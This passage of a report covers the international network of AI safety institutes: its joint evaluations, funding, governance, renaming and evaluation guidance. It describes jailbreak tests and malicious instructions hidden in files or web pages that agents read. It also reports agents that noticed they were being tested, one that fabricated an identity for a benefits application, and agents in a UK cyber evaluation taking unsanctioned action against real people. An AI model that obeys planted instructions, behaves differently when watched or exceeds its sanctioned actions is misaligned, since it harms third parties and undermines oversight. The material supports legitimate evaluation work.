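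F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Here the teams deliberately varied their methods. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples. Singapore's team also gave basic instructions but added four examples, and its score was 4.2 points higher. The American team gave no examples, but it had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. Because the Americans changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

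A basic prompt gives some idea of what an ordinary user will get, while a carefully refined one comes closer to showing what the model can do, so no single score is the "true" one. The refined prompt matters more when testing for dangerous abilities, because a determined criminal would also refine the prompt. The Network suggested reporting how scores vary across prompting methods. The teams also discussed registering experiment designs in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

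Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covers general academic knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have contributed to the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help to design such tests. This is a good practical argument for a broad membership, since Kenya could supply Swahili speakers more easily than the three institutes that ran the pilot.

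The pilot supports the view in NIST's July 2024 plan that general testing methods were ready for standardisation. A standard could require testers to report response limits, parsing rules and prompts, which would have saved the three teams some debugging. But the pilot used school mathematics, which has clear right answers. It offers little guidance on testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because testers may disagree about what counts as success in such a test.

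### The money for research on synthetic content

Before the meeting, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. The main concerns were fraud, impersonation, and sexual images of children or of people who had not consented.

| Funder | Pledge in US dollars |
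|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | $3.8 million for the fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia's science agency, CSIRO | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The pledges total $11.27 million with one year of Korean funding and $16.67 million with all four, counting only one year for Australia. The announced figure is correct on the lower count and looks modest against the higher one. However, USAID's pledge, the largest in the lower count, was only partly for research on synthetic content. It was for the safe use of AI in USAID's partner countries generally, including training and deployment, and NIST did not specify how much would go to the research. Without USAID, the lower total is $7.47 million.

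The Network had no budget of its own. The funding commitments were separate, made in response to a joint research agenda to study how well existing labels and watermarks resist tampering, find new ways to show where content came from, and build safeguards into models.

### Priorities, China and the missing link to standards

The two think tanks had published their advice shortly before the meeting. CSIS wanted the Network to choose a few achievable projects, beginning with a research agenda, and then to work towards common testing methods. Adan and colleagues recommended standards, information sharing and evaluations. They particularly wanted the members to agree on what belongs in a company's safety framework, the document explaining how it will reduce severe risks as its models become more capable. Several companies had promised such frameworks in Seoul, but Adan and colleagues counted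 only three that had published one.

The Network followed this advice in part. It presented a pilot test and a research agenda, but the agenda covered synthetic content, which neither think tank had made a priority. The topic may have appealed to the ten governments because they could discuss it without revealing much about national security. The Network did not announce a common view of safety frameworks.

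Both analyses also addressed who would run the Network, which had no secretariat or formal voting rules. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers, in which countries with established institutes would vote, countries with newer programmes would join working groups, and companies and outside experts would be observers. CSIS, which disclosed that Microsoft had helped fund its report, wanted influence to depend on what each member contributed. In practice, that would favour the United States and Britain. CSIS openly said that the United States had an interest in leading, because the EU's AI Office had to produce codes of practice for the most capable models by May 2025, almost all of those models came from US companies, and the Network gave Washington a chance to influence the rules. Such motives are normal in diplomacy, but they could make it harder for other members to treat the Network's methods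 as neutral science.

China was the most important country missing from the meeting. TIME reported that on the first day the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. In a recorded message to the meeting, Senator Chuck Schumer warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". In their mission statement, however, the members called for a general understanding of AI safety "globally", which they could hardly achieve without one of the two leading countries in AI.

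There were real reasons for caution, since techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can also help a rival build stronger systems, and some test results concern national security. Adan and colleagues suggested a compromise in which China would be an associate member without a vote, or particular Chinese research centres would observe limited projects. The pilot shows that this was feasible for at least some of the work, such as parsing answers to school mathematics questions, which gives no military advantage.

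China already takes part in SC 42, so a testing method that began in the Network could reach Chinese developers through that committee. Adan and colleagues hoped more generally that the Network, though not a standards body, would contribute to formal standards. Donelan had promised work on testing standards, and Latonero's job included relations with standards organisations. However, when NIST listed the earlier efforts behind the joint statement on risk assessment, it named the OECD and the G7 but neither ISO nor IEC. The results it announced in San Francisco also included no arrangement for passing the Network's methods to a standards body.

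## The Network's turn to evaluation methods and Tabassi's work at Brookings

Brookings announced on 30 January 2025, ten days after President Trump took office, that Tabassi would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. Over the next two years, the US government renamed its AI safety institute twice. In the same period, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and concentrated on how to test models.

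### From US AISI to CAISSI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists further duties, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". These duties put CAISI in an awkward position in the Network because one of its partners there, the EU's AI Office, was a foreign regulator.

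The body now has a third name, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Its list of duties now uses "SI" in place of "AI" but has otherwise changed little, and it still includes US dominance of international standards. The renaming is recent, since UK AISI was still writing "CAISI" in July 2026. UK AISI itself became the AI Security Institute in 2025, keeping its initials.

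### Ten languages, two kinds of grader

After the Llama pilot, the Network ran two larger joint tests. The first examined whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Nine of the Network's ten members took part. The United States is not listed as a participant, and the paper gives no reason.

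Accounts differ on who led the test. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, while Vij and colleagues name only Singapore. Singapore did most of the work. It ran the models in all ten languages, wrote the instructions for the graders and led the analysis. Japan's National Institute of Informatics developed one of the three sets of prompts, and Japan and Australia each repeated the test in one language.

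The English version had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, 148 were about privacy, and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 each. The institutes translated the prompts by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the results. A third AI model and people who knew the language then graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with the human grade counting where they disagreed.

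On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The paper does not reveal which model was which. Other languages tended to score slightly below English, though all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, English scored well below the best of the other languages for both models. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. That figure may be too low, because the testers put the system's instructions and the attack in a single message, which made it less clear which the model should obey.

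The institutes also tested whether an AI grader could replace human graders. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the AI grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, an error that makes a model look safer than it is. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader approved the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader thought that so much detail encouraged the user.

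The human grading had problems too. Canada's team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some of the supposedly malicious prompts were no longer valid tests. Most languages had few graders, and the results come from a single run per language.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role in the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but did not choose the models or define the measures, and no document gives it the right to repeat the test. The criticism is fair, but most other members were in much the same position because Singapore ran nearly everything. Kenya had somewhat more say in the next exercise, for which it wrote ten tasks about fraud.

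### Testing agents

That exercise tested AI agents, and the same nine members took part. UK AISI led the part on cyberattacks and posted about the exercise in July 2025 (*Updates on AISI's work*). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Two models used simulated tools to work through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but the testers had hidden a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent would read. A third kind left out important information, such as which of several people with the same name should receive a message.

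| | Language test | Agent test (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Safe results on average, better model | 85.1% | about 46% |
| Safe results on average, weaker model | 73.7% | about 23% |
| Disagreement between human and AI graders | up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one AI grader, 23–41% for the other |

The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the lower scores do not measure how much more dangerous agents are than chatbots. The pass rate for agents also reflects both danger and incompetence. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools, and in English about 30% of these tasks ended in execution failures. The French institute tried a grading prompt that checks separately for failed tool calls, which would make such scores easier to interpret.

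A better procedure may explain some of the extra disagreement between graders. After the language test, participants asked Singapore to keep the AI grader's verdicts off the main grading sheet so that they would not influence the human graders. If the verdicts had influenced them in the language test, the true disagreement was higher than the published figures.

Some agents also noticed that their surroundings were artificial, which happened at least seven times in English. One agent created a false identity for a US social security application, as asked, and added that it was crucial to use "such simulations" responsibly. Unrealistic tools explain much of this, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently when it is not being tested.

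### The new name

CAISI hosted the Network in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator.

The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress", and the government linked trust to wider adoption of AI. Two months later, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI said that it took part in line with the AI Action Plan and would "continue to advocate for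 U.S. interests".

Neither government explained why "safety" was dropped from the Network's name, though both had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes. One practical argument for the narrower name is that countries that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to report a margin of error. But the British statement describes the Network as a shared scientific project, while the American one describes it partly as a place to promote national methods.

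### What the members agreed on in February 2026

The Network published its first list of agreed practices in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they start and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. Evaluators should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and design the test to match. They should check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and give estimates of uncertainty. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists understand. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, as the members had begun to do in their own tests.

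Most of this is ordinary scientific practice. The open questions were harder:

- whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm
- what to test first when money, people and time are short
- how much to publish when details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability
- how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be
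- how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them

Members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit that month. UK AISI's list of posts has no account of that meeting, and the next Network event on it is in Seoul in July.

### The July guidance, step by step

The Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at the time of the Seoul meeting. It is written for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. It covers tests that software grades, mostly using existing benchmarks.

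An evaluator first writes down the reason for the test and exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then surveys the available benchmarks and, where possible, reads the questions. A benchmark is "saturated" if the best models all score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them, as was probably true of at least two used in the Llama pilot. It is "contaminated" if a model has seen the questions or answers in training.

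The evaluator then decides which settings to hold constant. The Network recommends grading every model by the same criteria but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

Capability elicitation is the search for a model's best performance. The evaluator tries different prompts and settings, but the final prompts and settings may suit only the questions used to develop them. To prevent this, the Network suggests splitting a benchmark into three separate sets: a few questions to try by hand, 70 to 80% of the benchmark to refine the method, and the remaining 20 to 30% to keep unseen for the final score.

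With 500 questions, that could mean 5 for the first trials, 370 for refinement and 125 for the score. If the model answers 80% of the 125 correctly, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 125) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. Using all 500 questions for the score would halve it, to 1.8 points, but the evaluator would have no unseen questions left. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark would not need such a big share for refinement.

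Before a full run, the evaluator tries the test on a small part of the data to catch mistakes. The logs should record all the model's inputs and outputs, the AI grader's verdicts, the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. The provider matters because the same model can have different capabilities when served by different providers. Evaluators should also read transcripts for signs that a model cheated, perhaps by finding the answers online, or detected that it was being tested.

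Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated benchmark evaluations, which was still out for public comment. (It is a different document from AI 200-2, NIST's later draft on assessing AI systems.) The Network took three design principles from AI 800-2: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. It also refers readers to the draft for more on objectives, benchmarks, settings and code. The Network uses the term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation", and takes its three-way split from UK AISI's own protocol. Some advice on choosing metrics came from Singapore. The American contribution is the largest, but the members evidently had room to add their own methods.

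The Network's first guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and "uplift" (how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task), as well as how to interpret results. Both joint tests of 2025 therefore fall largely outside it. Agents are due to receive particular attention in the next round. CAISSI has already produced its own draft on uplift, which NIST has opened for comment until 22 February 2027.

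UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members have also begun to answer the February questions. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about aims and methods while withholding material such as datasets on biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask what decision their work will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems.

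### Standards and the institutes in late 2026

The Network does not appear to have submitted any of this work to a standards body. UK AISI's account of Seoul mentions standards bodies only as partners for continued coordination. NIST has a planned route for its Zero Drafts, through the American national body to ISO and IEC. The Network has announced nothing similar for its guidance, though any member could in principle propose it through its own national body.

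UK AISI moved a little closer to formal standards on 12 October 2026, when it offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute argues that recent progress has outpaced several methods used to oversee advanced systems, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

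Earlier in the autumn, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The Network's July guidance recommends isolating test environments carefully, but leaves the details of doing this for agents to other publications.

The day after the proposal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will collaborate on security standards that work across borders and identify priorities for common international standards. They also plan to exchange views regularly on evaluation methods and to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance where appropriate. They will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the same cautious verb that Britain and the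 United States used about staff in 2024.

Britain made an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. In July it worked with CAISI to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. This bilateral work is not surprising, since two governments can share secrets more easily than ten. UK AISI lists no Network meeting after Seoul in its posts up to 26 October.

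### Tabassi's arguments since leaving government

Tabassi's clearest public statements on these subjects since 2025 concern transparency. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which Brookings and the Center for Democracy & Technology published on 21 January 2026, lists her alphabetically among its ten authors. It examines a voluntary scheme that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer 39 questions about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers.

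By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the submissions, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. They found that the scheme's flexibility had attracted very different organisations but made their answers hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some companies were unsure whether to write as developers or as users of AI.

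The Network had the same difficulty in its tests. Bogen and colleagues want company reports to have a clearer audience and stronger checks on the information. They also recommend a stable core of questions with modules that the organisers can update, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. That seems a reasonable compromise, but more demanding questions and checks could deter some of the volunteers the scheme depends on.

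Tabassi hosted the launch the next day, and Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) is an automated transcript of it. She called reporting schemes of this kind "a credible mechanism for demonstrating responsible AI practice". In her closing remarks she said many people were working on different forms of transparency and someone needed to connect their efforts, but she did not say which organisation should do so. She hoped these efforts would lead to a standard or set of standards that could be "the backbone" of responsible AI and of many discussions about regulation. This continues the case for standards she made at NIST.

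Phil Dawson, a speaker from Armilla AI, described how a standard can matter without a law requiring it. His firm insures companies against AI risks and asks applicants whether they follow ISO/IEC 42001. He said that over 200 companies had obtained certification, which he did not consider many, and that his firm hoped to encourage more to do so.

The best evidence of Tabassi's part in Zero Drafts also comes from the launch, where Dunietz, who runs the project at NIST, said the idea was "really largely" hers. She joked that the audience now knew whom to blame. She had left NIST for her new appointment just as the pilot began, so her former colleagues had to carry it out.

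Her current connection with SC 42 is uncertain. The text of her Brookings profile describes her as a current member, but the list below it puts SC 42 among her past positions. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

At the launch, Dunietz expected to publish the documentation draft within a couple of months and expected it to reach ISO and IEC by the end of 2026. Tabassi put the target at autumn 2026, give or take a quarter. NIST released the draft only at the end of July, and the American national body must still decide what to do with the finished text.
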